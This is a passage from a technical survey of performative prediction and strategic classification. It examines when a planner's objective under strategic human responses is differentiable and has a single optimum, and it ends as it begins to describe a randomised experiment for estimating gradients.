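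When the noise variance is just above the minimum, the response is smooth but very steep. At a variance of 1.5, the intended report falls by up to about 4.2 for each unit increase in the cutoff. This maximum rate shrinks to 1 only when the variance reaches 2.42, twice the minimum. Sahoo and Wager use this stronger condition on the variance to show that the cutoff settles down when agents compete for limited places. Where the response is steep, a planner has to take very small gradient steps, because the slope at one cutoff poorly predicts the slope at the next.

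### When an agent has no best report

A smooth formula for the response doesn't guarantee that agents have a best report. Take Munro's price-discrimination simulation from the previous section. A customer who buys Y = V − W units at the price W = p₀ + p₁X has the utility

Y(V − W) − Y²/2 − (X − Z)²/(2γ)

where Z is the honest report and γ is the customer's ability to manipulate. Substituting Y = V − W turns the first two terms into (V − W)²/2. Setting the derivative with respect to X to zero gives the response in the paper:

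x = (Z − γp₁(V − p₀)) / (1 − p₁²γ)

The second derivative of the utility is p₁² − 1/γ, which is negative only if p₁²γ is less than 1. Customers with γ above 1/p₁² have no finite best report. Lowering X reduces the price and makes them buy more, so their gain grows with the square of the change in X, faster than the cost does. Since γ is uniform between 0 and 3, such customers exist once p₁ exceeds 1/√3, about 0.577. At p₁ = 0.6 they are 7% of the population.

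The formula still returns a number for these customers, but that number is their worst report. For example, when p₀ = 0, p₁ = 1, γ = 2, Z = 15 and V = 20, the formula gives a report of 25, which has a utility of −12.5, whereas the honest report of 15 has a utility of 12.5.

Problems start at values of p₁ well below 0.577. If no customers manipulated their reports, the best rule would be p₀ = 2.5 and p₁ = 0.5. Under that rule, a customer with Z = 15, V = 20 and γ = 3 does best by reporting −45. The price is then −20, so the seller pays this customer to take 40 units.

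More generally, manipulation multiplies a customer's demand by 1/(1 − p₁²γ). Revenue from one customer is VY − Y², so average revenue depends on the average of the squared multiplier over γ, which is 1/(1 − 3p₁²). This average is 4 at p₁ = 0.5 and about 40 at p₁ = 0.57, and it grows without bound as p₁ approaches 0.577. Average revenue therefore falls towards minus infinity, and the model satisfies Assumption 1 only when |p₁| < 0.577. A floor on the price would ensure that every customer has a best report, but it would also put a kink in the response of customers who reach the floor.

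### Jumps that average out

The planner needs a smooth average, which is possible even when individual agents' reports jump. This happens in the earlier cutoff example, without noise and with k = 0.2, if original reports are uniformly distributed with 10% of agents in each unit. About 32% of agents then have an original report at most 3.16 below the cutoff, and all of them report exactly s. If the cutoff rises by a small t, these agents raise their reports by t, which adds 0.316t to the average report. But a share 0.1t of agents now stop meeting the cutoff and lower their reports by 3.16 each, which subtracts 0.316t and leaves the average unchanged.

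Averaging the individual slopes would give 0.316 instead of zero because, as in COUPON, these slopes leave out the jumps. The average here has a derivative, but Lemma 1 gives the wrong value for it. Kinks don't cause this error, because an agent near a kink changes its report only a little when the rule changes a little, and the few agents at the kink have no effect on the average in the limit.

The 2023 version of Munro's paper handles the most extreme case, where there are only two possible reports, A and B, and nobody can respond smoothly. Suppose an agent values treatment at V and the two reports cost C_A and C_B. The agent reports A if

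V[δ(A) − δ(B)] ≥ C_A − C_B

where δ(A) and δ(B) are the treatment probabilities. Each agent switches abruptly at one value of δ(A) − δ(B). Among agents with the same V, the share who report A is the share whose cost difference is below V[δ(A) − δ(B)], and the slope of this share with respect to δ(A) is V times the density of the cost differences. In COUPON this is 5 × 0.1, or one half, which matches the earlier share of a/2 among always-buyers.

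Munro's Proposition 2 shows that the smoothness condition of the 2023 version holds for such agents if the cost difference has a density among strategic agents with the same treatment effect. The proposition also covers agents who misperceive the rule or dislike risk. Strictly, a density guarantees a slope only at almost every point, while a continuous density guarantees one everywhere.

Without variation in costs, the objective can jump. Suppose every always-buyer in COUPON could imitate a reluctant buyer for exactly $4. None of them would imitate while the coupon probability a was below 0.8, and all of them would above it. Average profit would rise steadily to $6.50 as a approached 0.8 and then drop to $4.50. The slope would be 1.875 everywhere below 0.8, giving no indication of the drop, so gradient ascent would keep increasing a past 0.8.

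A little variation in imitation costs technically solves the problem. If they ranged uniformly from $3.90 to $4.10, profit would be continuous and have a slope everywhere except at a = 0.78 and a = 0.82. But the slope would change from about 1.9 just below 0.78 to about −47 just above it, so the firm would still get no useful warning of the steep fall in profit.

Variation in agents' costs doesn't ensure that the gradient exists if every agent's utility jumps at the same policy. In Munro's counterexample, agents value treatment only when its probability exceeds one half. Suppose report A is free and never leads to treatment, while report B costs each agent a different amount between 0 and 1. If B leads to treatment with a probability just below one half, everyone reports A. If the probability is just above one half, treatment is worth 1 to every agent, which is more than B costs any of them,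 so everyone reports B. The share reporting B therefore jumps from 0 to 1. If agents had different cutoffs, with a continuous density around one half, the shares would again change smoothly.

### A weaker kind of derivative

Between 2021 and 2023, Munro moved the smoothness requirement from individual agents to the population. The March 2022 version assumes that the share of agents making each report and those agents' average outcomes with and without treatment are differentiable in the treatment probabilities. The 2023 version requires only a directional (Gateaux) derivative.

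A direction h assigns to each report x a change h(x) in the treatment probability. The planner moves from the rule δ to δ + th, and the Gateaux derivative is the limit of

[Π(δ + th) − Π(δ)] / t

as t shrinks to zero. To guarantee this limit, Theorem 1 of the 2023 version looks at the average of δ(X)τ, where τ is an agent's own treatment effect. It keeps the function δ unchanged and lets only the joint distribution of X and τ shift as the rule moves in direction h. The average must change at a definite rate, and the rate must have the form Σ h(x)s(x). The Gateaux derivative of the objective is then

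Σ h(x)[f(x)τ(x) + s(x)]

with an integral in place of the sum when reports are continuous. The bracket contains the direct and indirect effects from the previous section.

Munro gives an example that meets this condition but fails a simpler one, which requires that, among agents with the same treatment effect, the share making each report be differentiable. Treatment effects are uniform between −2 and 2, and an agent with effect τ reports A if D = δ(A) − δ(B) is at least τ. Agents with the same effect switch together, so the share of them reporting A jumps from zero to one. Agents with different effects switch at different values of D, so the objective, D(D² − 4)/8, is smooth. Its slope with respect to δ(A) is the sum of a direct effect, (D² − 4)/8, and an indirect effect, D²/4.

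A Gateaux derivative is weaker than an ordinary one because it describes only changes along straight lines. The function u³v/(u⁶ + v²), set to zero at the origin, has a slope of zero there in every direction. Yet it equals one half along the curve v = u³ away from the origin, so it isn't even continuous there. Munro needs only straight lines to test whether a small move from a proposed rule towards another would improve it. Gradient ascent needs more, because each step uses the slopes to predict the effect of changing all the parameters together. When there are finitely many reports, it is enough that the slopes are continuous in the treatment probabilities.

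### Spikes and gaps at a cutoff

The usual model of strategic agents makes the distribution of reports discontinuous when a rule accepts or rejects people. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, study agents who know the rule exactly and change their features only if acceptance is worth the cost. These agents move to the boundary or not at all. Proposition 1 shows that, under any cost that rises with distance, if anyone's response alters the distribution, the new distribution can't be continuous. It must have a spike at the boundary, and a similar argument shows that it must have an empty stretch below it.

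Jagadeesan and colleagues find that varied costs don't remove the problem in their model, which seems to conflict with Munro's result that varied costs smooth out individual jumps. In their model, costs affect who moves but not where they move to, so everyone who moves still lands on the boundary. If agents only approximately maximise their utility, they may overshoot the boundary and spread out the spike, but none stops short of it, so the gap remains.

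The two results concern different things, as an example shows. Suppose original scores are uniform between 0 and 10, the cutoff is 6, and everyone is willing to raise their score by up to 1 to get in. The 10% of people between 5 and 6 all move to 6, so half the population gets in. If the cutoff rises to 6.01 and people respond, the share falls smoothly to 49.9%. If their reports stay fixed, everyone who moved to 6 fails and the share drops to 39.9%. If the cutoff falls to 5.99 with reports fixed, nobody new gets in, because no reported scores lie between 5 and 6.

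The total effect of moving the cutoff therefore has a well-defined slope, but the direct effect does not, so the total slope can't be split into direct and indirect effects. This doesn't affect a planner who can measure the total slope, but one who updates the rule by gradient steps on the latest data, treating reports as fixed, has no gradient to follow. Jagadeesan and colleagues make this point when they say that repeated gradient descent is not well-defined under the standard model.

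Real distributions rarely have such spikes. In US credit data from 2003, when lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620 for prime-rate loans, scores appear continuous across the whole range. Restaurant ratings on Yelp show no significant break at the points where the site rounds to the next half star. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did have breaks at the cutoffs because teachers nudged marks upwards while grading, but the breaks disappeared after reforms in 2012.

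This is good evidence that few people can place their reports exactly at a cutoff. It is weaker evidence about the planner's gradient, because we can't tell from a smooth distribution of scores under one cutoff how scores would change under another. Lenders also use different cutoffs and other information about borrowers, as Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge.

### How noise repairs the response

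Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model called noisy response, in which each agent reacts to a slightly wrong version of the rule. With a cutoff s, an agent perceives s + η, where η is normal with standard deviation σ, and responds optimally to that. Let f and F be the density and distribution function of original scores, and let Δ be the largest increase that an agent can afford. The density of reports at x is then

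f(x) · Pr(an agent at x stays put) + φσ(x − s) · [F(x) − F(x − Δ)]

where φσ is the density of η. The second term counts the agents who move to x because they believe the cutoff is there. Both terms change smoothly with s. The spike becomes a hump, and some agents undershoot the true cutoff, which fills the gap.

The paper also bounds how quickly the distribution can change. If the cutoff moves from s to s′, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most |s − s′|/(2σ). This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of reports. With σ = 0.1, moving the cutoff by 0.01 changes the probability of any set by at most 5 percentage points. The bound grows as σ shrinks, so a nearly perfect population can still have very large slopes.

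In noisy response, any positive amount of noise is enough for the gradient to exist, whereas Sahoo and Wager need a minimum variance. This is because their noise has to smooth each agent's own choice, which it does because the agent knows the final report will be uncertain and adjusts to that. In noisy response, each agent's response still jumps, but agents misperceive the rule differently, so their responses jump at different cutoffs and to different places. Jagadeesan and colleagues put the noise in the perceived rule because noise in the report could make agents spend more than acceptance is worth to them.

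A field experiment in Kenya by Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight gives this some support. Participants earned a reward if an app guessed that they had a high income. Those who saw the rule's coefficients tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but their responses varied a lot. Those who didn't see them often moved in the wrong direction. Secrecy therefore increased the noise but wasn't its only cause.

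### Adding randomness to the rule or to the model

A planner can also smooth the average response by randomising the policy. *Black-Box Followers, White-Box Leaders* (2026) considers a leader who can observe followers' responses but has no formula for them. If the response is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its rate of change has a fixed upper limit, its average over small random changes to the policy is continuously differentiable and so has no kinks.

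The result doesn't cover jumps, which the same averaging turns into ramps. In the version of COUPON where imitation always costs $4, suppose the firm draws each customer's coupon probability uniformly between a − 0.02 and a + 0.02. The average share of imitators then rises in a straight line from zero at a = 0.78 to one at a = 0.82, so it is continuous but has a kink at each end. The firm is also now using the slope of its average profit under randomised rules, and near the jump this average can differ from the profit of any single rule.

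Auction theorists use a similar device. In *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms* (2026), buyers with limited budgets scale down their bids by a pacing multiplier, and a tiny change in a bid can change who wins. Adding small random perturbations to the bids makes expected allocations and payments continuous in each multiplier, as long as no single perturbation value has positive probability. Continuity is enough for the paper's goal, which is to prove that an equilibrium exists.

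Smoothing the rule only inside a model of the agents is riskier. Programmers often replace an accept-or-reject classifier with a differentiable score so that they can compute agents' responses by gradient ascent. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) points out that this changes the agent's problem, and that the computed responses sometimes cost more than acceptance is worth. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) finds that, in a linear test case, the method also misses some of the rejected people who could profitably gain acceptance.

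Both errors appear in a small example. Let acceptance be worth 2, let the cutoff be 0, and let moving a score from x to z cost (z − x)². Someone at −1.2 should move to 0, at a cost of 1.44. If the model instead rewards the score z itself, everyone moves up by 0.5, so this person stops at −0.7 and remains rejected. If the model rewards 4z, everyone moves up by 2 at a cost of 4, including people already above the cutoff. The 2025 paper proposes keeping the acceptance requirement as an explicit constraint and solving the agent's problem with Lagrange multipliers, which penalise violations of the constraint.

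## What guarantees a single optimum?

A strongly concave objective has exactly one maximum, so gradient ascent can't stop at a suboptimal local maximum. A planner can rarely check for strong concavity directly, but some facts about how agents respond imply it, or something close to it.

### Three degrees of concavity

Take two policies β and β′ and a number t strictly between 0 and 1. The policy tβ + (1 − t)β′ lies on the straight line between them. The objective Π is concave if, for every such choice,

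Π(tβ + (1 − t)β′) ≥ tΠ(β) + (1 − t)Π(β′)

It is strictly concave if the left side is always larger when β and β′ differ. It is strongly concave with constant σ > 0 if the left side is larger by a definite margin:

Π(tβ + (1 − t)β′) ≥ tΠ(β) + (1 − t)Π(β′) + (σ/2) t(1 − t)‖β − β′‖²

where ‖β − β′‖ is the distance between the policies. If Π has continuous second derivatives, strong concavity means that the second derivative is at most −σ at every point and in every direction.

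The earlier example −(β − 3)² has a second derivative of −2 everywhere, so it is strongly concave with σ = 2. The function −β⁴ is strictly concave, but its second derivative is zero at β = 0, so no positive σ works. A function that is only concave can have a flat top, in which case many policies are optimal. Strict concavity rules out a flat top but doesn't ensure that a maximum exists. For example, −e^β is strictly concave, but it rises towards zero as β falls without ever reaching it.

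Papers on prediction usually minimise a loss instead of maximising an objective. Minimising a convex loss is equivalent to maximising a concave objective, because the negative of a convex function is concave.

### Why strong concavity gives exactly one maximiser

Suppose the planner can choose any policy in a closed convex set K, meaning that K contains its boundary and the line segment between any two of its points. Suppose also that Π is differentiable and strongly concave on K.

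There can't be two maximisers. If two different points β and β′ both reached the highest value M, their midpoint would also be in K. Setting t = ½ in the definition shows that the midpoint's value would be at least M + (σ/8)‖β − β′‖², which contradicts M being the highest value.

There is at least one. Pick any policy β₀ in K and let g be the gradient there. Strong concavity keeps the objective below a downward parabola:

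Π(β) ≤ Π(β₀) + g·(β − β₀) − (σ/2)‖β − β₀‖²

For policies farther than 2‖g‖/σ from β₀, the right side is less than Π(β₀), so none of them can be optimal. The rest of K is closed and bounded, and a continuous function has a maximum on such a set.

The parabola also limits how much the planner can still gain. Its highest point is ‖g‖²/(2σ) above Π(β₀), so no policy can beat β₀ by more than that. With σ = 2 and a slope of 0.1, the remaining gain is at most 0.0025. A planner who doesn't know σ can't bound the gain this way, because even with a small slope at β₀, Π could keep rising slowly over a long distance.

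### Optima on the boundary

If the best policy is in the interior of K, the gradient there is zero, since otherwise a small step along the gradient would improve the policy. For a concave objective, any policy with a zero gradient is a maximum.

On the boundary, the gradient at the best policy may point out of K, towards policies that the planner can't choose. The general condition for a maximum β* of a concave objective is

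∇Π(β*)·(β − β*) ≤ 0 for every β in K

so no permitted direction leads uphill. If K consists of the policies that satisfy some constraints g_j(β) ≤ 0, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions express the same idea:

∇Π(β*) = Σ λ_j ∇g_j(β*), with λ_j ≥ 0 and λ_j g_j(β*) = 0

Each multiplier λ_j measures how much the planner would gain from slightly relaxing that constraint, and it is zero for constraints that don't bind. When Π is concave and the functions g_j are convex, any permitted policy that meets these conditions is a maximum. Every maximum meets them if at least one policy satisfies all the constraints with strict inequality.

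For treatment probabilities between 0 and 1, the KKT conditions are the three-part test given earlier for δ(x). At the best rule in COUPON (a = 0.75, b = 0), the objective's slope is zero in a and −0.625 in b, so the constraint b ≥ 0 has a multiplier of 0.625. If the firm had to give coupons to 1% of the people who buy at once (b = 0.01), it would lose about $0.006 per customer.

### Munro's assumption

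In the February 2021 version of his paper, Munro assumes that Π is σ-strongly concave (Assumption 2). Because the parameters can take any real values, the best rule is then the only solution of ∇Π(β) = 0. Munro acknowledges that a planner can't verify the assumption in advance, and that without it his procedure may stop at a local maximum or a saddle point. He adds that gradient methods often work on objectives that aren't concave, as in neural network training. This offers limited reassurance to a planner with two or three parameters, because large networks tend to have many solutions that are about equally good.

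Munro's convergence theorem also assumes that the gradient never exceeds a fixed size. This contradicts Assumption 2 if the parameters can take any real values, because a strongly concave function gets steeper without limit away from its peak. Both assumptions can hold only on a bounded set of policies, so the best policy could be on the boundary.

The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) explains why it is hard to confirm that a rule is the best one. Data collected under a rule are enough to check whether that rule is best for those data. To confirm that it is best overall, the planner also has to know how each alternative would perform on the data it would produce.

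### Single optima without strong concavity

Strong concavity is sufficient for a single optimum but not necessary. In PREDICTION, the prediction error Y − W equals R + (1 − β₁)Z − β₀ − γβ₁². Its average square is

1 + (1 − β₁)² + 0.1875β₁⁴ + (β₀ + 0.75β₁²)²

where 0.75 is the mean of γ and 0.1875 is its variance. This loss isn't convex. Fix β₀ at −1. The loss is then 3 at β₁ = 0, but about 1.92 at β₁ = 0.5 and 3.92 at β₁ = −0.5, which average 2.92. A convex loss could not be higher at the midpoint than the average of the two ends.

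Even so, the loss has only one stationary point. For any β₁, the best β₀ is −0.75β₁², which makes the last square zero. The remaining terms have a second derivative of at least 2, so their only minimum is where 0.375β₁³ + β₁ = 1. This gives β₁ ≈ 0.805, β₀ ≈ −0.49 and a loss of about 1.117. Munro's simulation gives an average of 1.1176 for a planner with full information.

The loss is non-convex only because of how the platform parameterises its rule. If we describe each rule by β₁ and its average prediction c = β₀ + 0.75β₁², instead of by β₀ and β₁, the loss becomes 1 + (1 − β₁)² + 0.1875β₁⁴ + c², which is strongly convex with constant 2. The rules and their losses are the same as before. A smooth change of parameters can make a loss convex or non-convex, but it can't change the number of optima.

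Average profit in COUPON, as a function of both coupon probabilities, is

5 + 1.875a − 2.5b − 1.25(a − b)²

when a is at least b. (When b is larger, nobody imitates and the squared term disappears.) This is concave but not strongly concave. If the firm raises a and b together, profit falls in a straight line, by 0.625 per unit, with no curvature at all. The only maximum is still a = 0.75 and b = 0.

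Average profit in the product-upgrade example is 5 + 1.25a + 0.625a², which curves upward and so isn't concave. Its single maximum is at the boundary, a = 1.

Munro's price-discrimination simulation also violates Assumption 2. At p₀ = 12 and p₁ = 0, average revenue curves upward as the seller raises p₁ and lowers p₀ by 15 times as much. This change would keep the average price constant if customers reported honestly. So the objective isn't concave in either of Munro's two simulations, yet his gradient method approached the best rule in both.

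### Two optima in a smooth problem

A smooth objective can have more than one maximum. In a modified version of COUPON, 45% of always-buyers have imitation costs between $2.00 and $2.02, with a continuous density, the rest have costs above $5, and b stays at zero. A coupon with probability a is worth 5a to an always-buyer, so nobody imitates until a reaches 0.4. Up to that point, profit rises by 1.875 per unit of a, so at a = 0.4 the coupons add $0.75 per customer.

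Just above a = 0.4, the 45% start to imitate. They are 22.5% of all customers, and each coupon they get costs the firm $5, so the gain from coupons drops to about $0.30 at a = 0.404. It then rises by $0.75 per unit of a and returns to $0.75 at a = 1. The two peaks are nearly equal, and a tiny change in the 45% share would make them exactly equal.

The firm may not care which peak it reaches, but the difference matters to its customers. At a = 0.4, 20% of all customers get a coupon, compared with 72.5% at a = 1, including every reluctant buyer. If only 40% of always-buyers had the low costs, the firm would prefer full treatment, which would add $0.875 per customer, but gradient ascent from a = 0 with small steps would stop near 0.4 and forgo $0.125 of that.

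In the 45% version, the slope is 1.875 at a = 0.2 and 0.75 at a = 0.7. A concave objective would also have falling slopes, so the firm couldn't detect the problem from these two slopes alone, but it could by also using the profit levels. Profit is $5.525 at a = 0.7, so if it were concave, it could be at most 5.525 − 0.5 × 0.75 = $5.15 at a = 0.2, and it is actually $5.375. A planner who measures both profit and slope at a few policies can therefore sometimes refute concavity, though no finite number of measurements can confirm it.

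Whether this objective is concave depends on how imitation costs are distributed among always-buyers. Let g(c) be the density of those costs. The second derivative of profit with respect to a is −12.5[2g(c) + cg′(c)], where c = 5a, so profit is concave exactly when c²g(c) never falls as c goes from 0 to 5. Uniform and rising densities meet this condition, as do densities that fall no faster than 1/c². The condition fails when many people have nearly the same cost and few have slightly higher ones, which could happen if a browser extension gave everyone who installed it the same easy way to imitate.

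### Where the curvature comes from

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a well-behaved loss function isn't enough, because even a strongly convex loss and a simple response can produce an average loss that isn't convex. To see why, let Λ(r, β) be the average loss when agents respond to a rule r but the planner applies the rule β. The planner's actual loss is Λ(β, β). With one parameter, its second derivative is

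∂²Λ/∂β² + ∂²Λ/∂r² + 2 ∂²Λ/∂r∂β

The rule curvature, ∂²Λ/∂β², is the curvature a planner sees when reports are fixed. The response curvature, ∂²Λ/∂r², describes how the loss of an unchanged rule varies as agents respond to different announcements. The interaction, ∂²Λ/∂r∂β, is positive if raising β adds more to the loss when responses are stronger.

| Example, with minus profit as the loss where relevant | Rule curvature | Response curvature | Twice the interaction | Total |
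| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COUPON, changing a | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Product upgrade, changing a | 0 | 0 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| PREDICTION, changing β₁ at β₀ = −1, β₁ = 0 | 2 | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| PREDICTION, changing β₁ at the optimum | 2.97 | 0.97 | 2.43 | 6.37 |

In COUPON and the upgrade example, all the curvature comes from the interaction. The interaction is positive in COUPON, where treating the people who switch costs the firm money, and negative in the upgrade example, where treating them earns money. It is also negative in PREDICTION at β₀ = −1, because the platform's predictions are too low there and inflated clicks bring them closer to the truth.

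### When agents respond only a little

Miller and colleagues derive convexity from four properties of the loss and the data:

- With the data distribution fixed, the average loss is strongly convex in the parameters, with constant μ.
- Moving a data point by a distance d changes the gradient of its loss with respect to the parameters by at most Ld.
- Changing the parameters by a distance d moves the data distribution by at most εd. The measure is the Wasserstein-1 or earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other.
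- For any fixed model, the average loss on the data that tβ + (1 − t)β′ brings about is no higher than on a mixture of the data from β and β′, in the proportions t and 1 − t. Miller and colleagues call this mixture dominance.

The planner's loss is then strongly convex with constant μ − 2εL, provided this is positive. The rule curvature is at least μ. Mixture dominance means Λ is convex in r, so the response curvature is at least zero. The interaction is at least −εL, because changing the announced rule by one unit moves the data by at most ε, which changes the gradient by at most εL.

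Miller and colleagues also show that the bound can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose every data point z equals εβ and the loss is −Lβz + ½μβ². The planner's loss is then (½μ − εL)β². Take μ = L = 1 and let β range from −1 to 1. With ε = 0.4, the loss is 0.1β² and the only optimum is zero. With ε = 0.6, it is −0.1β², so zero is the worst choice and there are two optima, at −1 and 1.

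Mixture dominance restricts how agents respond as well as how the loss behaves. If each agent's report is a linear function of the parameters plus a constant, the mixture has the same average report as the blended policy, but its reports are more spread out. A loss that is convex in the reports is then higher on the mixture, so the condition is met. The condition fails when many agents change their reports abruptly at the same policy. In the version of COUPON with two peaks, 45% of always-buyers imitate at a = 0.65, but only 22.5% do in an equal mixture of the populations at a = 0.3 and a = 1, so the blended policy is worse for the firm than the mixture.

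The requirement that ε be below μ/(2L) is usually much harder to meet. In PREDICTION, ε is 0.75, the mean of γ. No finite L exists because the gradient of the squared error contains X² and X is unbounded. Even if clicks and quality stayed between −3 and 3, L would be at least 6 once the platform considered a weight of 1. Since μ is at most 2, ε would have to be below about 0.17. COUPON fails the requirement because minus profit is linear in a when reports are fixed, which makes μ zero. The theorem limits ε because agents' responses can destroy convexity, but in COUPON the interaction between a and the reports is the only source of concavity in profit.

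The bound is easier to meet if part of the population can't respond. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the constant becomes μ − 2(1 − α)εL when a share α of the data is unaffected by the rule. If 80% of the data is unaffected, the rest can respond five times as strongly before the guarantee fails.

A planner may still do well outside the bound. In a credit-scoring simulation, Miller and colleagues compare ε = 0.0001, which satisfies the bound, with ε = 100, which far exceeds it. A method that fits a model of the response and then optimises was only slightly less accurate at ε = 100. A search that used only measured losses failed to reach a useful accuracy there, despite extensive tuning.

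### When responses are linear

The bound μ − 2εL treats the response curvature as zero, but it is often positive. Miller and colleagues obtain a stronger result for location-scale families, in which each data point is a fixed random draw that the rule shifts and stretches by amounts linear in the parameters. In the earlier example of normal data with mean εβ and loss ½(z − β)², the rule curvature is 1, the response curvature is ε² and twice the interaction is −2ε, which sum to (1 − ε)². The general bound guarantees a single optimum only when ε is below ½, whereas the actual loss is convex for every ε. At ε = 1, the data move exactly as far as the prediction does, so every β has the same loss and there is no single optimum, even though the problem is convex.

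Convexity also follows, however strongly agents respond, if the loss is jointly convex in the data and the parameters and each data point is a linear function of the parameters plus a constant. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) proves that Λ(r, β) is then jointly convex, so the planner's loss Λ(β, β) is convex too. In the election example described earlier, if the forecast shifts the vote margin by an amount linear in the parameters, the forecast error is also linear in them, and its square is convex.

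Whether a single optimum is guaranteed can depend on whether the outcome or the features respond to the rule. When people change a feature, the rule multiplies the new value by the feature's weight. In PREDICTION, the response γβ₁ is linear in the weight β₁, but it contributes γβ₁² to the prediction, and the squared error isn't jointly convex in X and β₁.

Linearity is a strong assumption about how agents behave. It requires that raising a weight from 0.1 to 0.2 change each report by as much as raising it from 0.8 to 0.9. Agents respond this way if their manipulation costs are quadratic and they gain in proportion to their score, but not if they face fixed costs or limits on what they can report.

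### When responses make the planner's task harder

*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* starts from the agents' costs. A planner classifies emails, say, by a linear score β·x, and spammers want a high score. Changing the features by w costs a spammer f(w), which must satisfy three conditions:

- f(w) is positive unless w is zero.
- f is convex.
- f is homogeneous of some degree r above 1, so doubling every change multiplies the cost by 2^r.

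The largest net gain a spammer can get from manipulation is f*(β), the maximum of β·w − f(w) over all w. This expression is linear in β for each w, and a maximum of linear functions is convex, so f* is convex. The paper shows that the score after manipulation is β·x + s f*(β), where 1/r + 1/s = 1, so the score is also convex in β. With the quadratic cost w²/(2k), for example, the score is βx + kβ². The logistic and hinge losses, two standard classification losses, are convex and rise with a spammer's score, so the planner's loss on each spammer is convex in β.

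This result puts no limit on how strongly agents respond. It also allows agents to differ in their costs and original features, because a sum of convex losses is convex. But the conditions on costs matter. If the cost is proportional to the distance moved, agents do nothing while the weights are small and have no finite best response once the weights pass a threshold. The same problem arises if manipulation is free in some direction.

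The model also assumes that each extra point of score is worth the same to an agent, which doesn't fit an accept-or-reject cutoff, and that only spammers manipulate. If a legitimate sender with x = 0 and a cost of w²/2 also manipulated, the score would be β² and the hinge loss would be max(0, 1 − β²), which peaks at β = 0 and is zero when |β| ≥ 1. The paper defends the second assumption by arguing that a spam filter shouldn't depend on legitimate senders gaming it. That is a reason to design for a population in which only spammers manipulate, but it isn't evidence that real populations behave this way.

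Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*, obtain a similar result without modelling costs. They assume that the features of the unfavoured class shift by Sβ, where S is a matrix, and those of the favoured class do not change. The shift adds βᵀSβ to each unfavoured agent's score. If S is positive semidefinite, this is never negative, so the response makes the classes harder to tell apart. The average loss is then convex for the logistic and hinge losses, however large S is. This condition on S always holds when the unfavoured agents are self-interested and have quadratic costs.

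The favoured class may also respond, but only in a way that lowers its scores, which is the opposite of what applicants who want to be accepted would do.

Cyffers and colleagues also state the result for a quadratic loss, but that case seems to need a further condition. Suppose the score is β times an agent's feature, the loss on an unfavoured agent is (1 + score)², and everyone in that class starts with a feature of −3 and raises it by 0.5β. The loss is 9 at β = 2, 12.25 at β = 3 and 9 again at β = 4, so it isn't convex, and adding a small favoured class wouldn't change that. The argument for the other losses works because they never fall when an unfavoured agent's score rises. A squared error also penalises scores that are too low, so manipulation can reduce it.

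A pricing example in the same paper shows most clearly that the direction of the response can matter more than its size. A seller sets a price p, and demand is 10 − 2p. Revenue, 10p − 2p², is strongly concave and highest at p = 2.5. With demand fixed, revenue would be linear in the price, so the curvature comes entirely from customers' response. A stronger response makes revenue more concave, but if demand rose with the price, even slightly, revenue would be convex.

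These results establish convexity but not always strong convexity, so several policies may be optimal. In a convex problem, the optimal policies form a single connected set, and a gradient method can't get stuck at a worse local optimum. Adding a small penalty proportional to ‖β‖² makes the optimal policy unique but slightly changes the objective.

### Conditions weaker than convexity

A planner who wants gradient ascent to end in the right place doesn't need convexity between every pair of policies. It is enough that the slope at each policy leads towards the optimum. One such condition is the restricted secant inequality, which for a loss with a single optimum β* is

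∇loss(β)·(β − β*) ≥ κ‖β − β*‖²

for some κ > 0. It means that a small step straight towards β* always reduces the loss, and that the gradient is zero nowhere else.

Zhao (2022), in *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions*, looks for conditions of this kind that carry over from fixed data to data that respond to the policy. One theorem assumes that the loss on the data produced by the optimal policy satisfies a weakened form of strong convexity, which compares each policy only with the optimum. If mixture dominance also holds and ε is at most μ/(2L), every stationary point of the planner's actual loss is optimal. Another theorem concerns the restricted secant inequality, but its proof gives a positive constant only at some distance from the optimum.

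Both theorems assume that the optimal rule is also the best rule for the reports it brings about. At an interior optimum, the direct effect is then zero, so the indirect effect must be zero too. Zhao acknowledges that the two kinds of best rule generally differ. With strategic agents, the two coincide only in special cases, such as PREDICTION with the same γ for every producer. The indirect effect at the optimum is about −0.20 in the usual version of PREDICTION and about −0.94 in COUPON.

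PREDICTION nevertheless satisfies the restricted secant inequality. Write d for β₁ − β₁* and c for the average prediction β₀ + 0.75β₁². The left side of the inequality is then

d²[2 + 0.75(β₁² + β₁β₁* + β₁*²)] + 2c² + 1.5cd²

Only the last term can be negative. This happens when predictions are too low on average, but the other terms always outweigh it. The platform therefore lowers its loss by moving straight towards the optimum from any starting rule, even where the loss isn't convex.

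## How can the gradient be measured without a model of behaviour?

The planner can measure the gradient by giving different agents slightly different rules and comparing the results. Munro proposes this in the February 2021 version of the paper, adapting a method that Wager and Xu (2019) developed in *Experimenting in Equilibrium* for setting payments to freelance workers. The planner doesn't need a utility function for the agents or a formula for the response function.

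### One round of the experiment

The planner chooses a batch size n, a perturbation size h and a step size η. The starting rule β can be a rough guess, such as the rule that would be best if reports were fixed. Suppose β has K parameters. Each period t then goes as follows:

1. A new batch of n agents arrives.
2. For each agent i, the planner tosses K fair coins to get a list of signs ε_i, each +1 or −1.
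3. The planner announces the rule β + hε_i to agent i, so each parameter is either h above or h below its central value.
4. The agent sees this personal rule and makes a report.
5. The planner applies the same personal rule to the report, observes the outcome and calculates the payoff π_i.
6. The planner regresses the n payoffs on the perturbations hε_i by ordinary least squares, without an intercept. The K coefficients, written Γ̂, are the estimated slopes.
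7. The central rule moves to β + 2ηΓ̂/(t + 1).

The gradient is multiplied by η in the first period, two thirds of η in the second and half of η in the third. In COUPON, with a central probability of 0.5 and h = 0.1, a coin toss gives a customer either a 60% or a 40% chance of a coupon for an item left in the cart.

### Why the regression finds the whole slope

With one parameter, the regression coefficient is approximately

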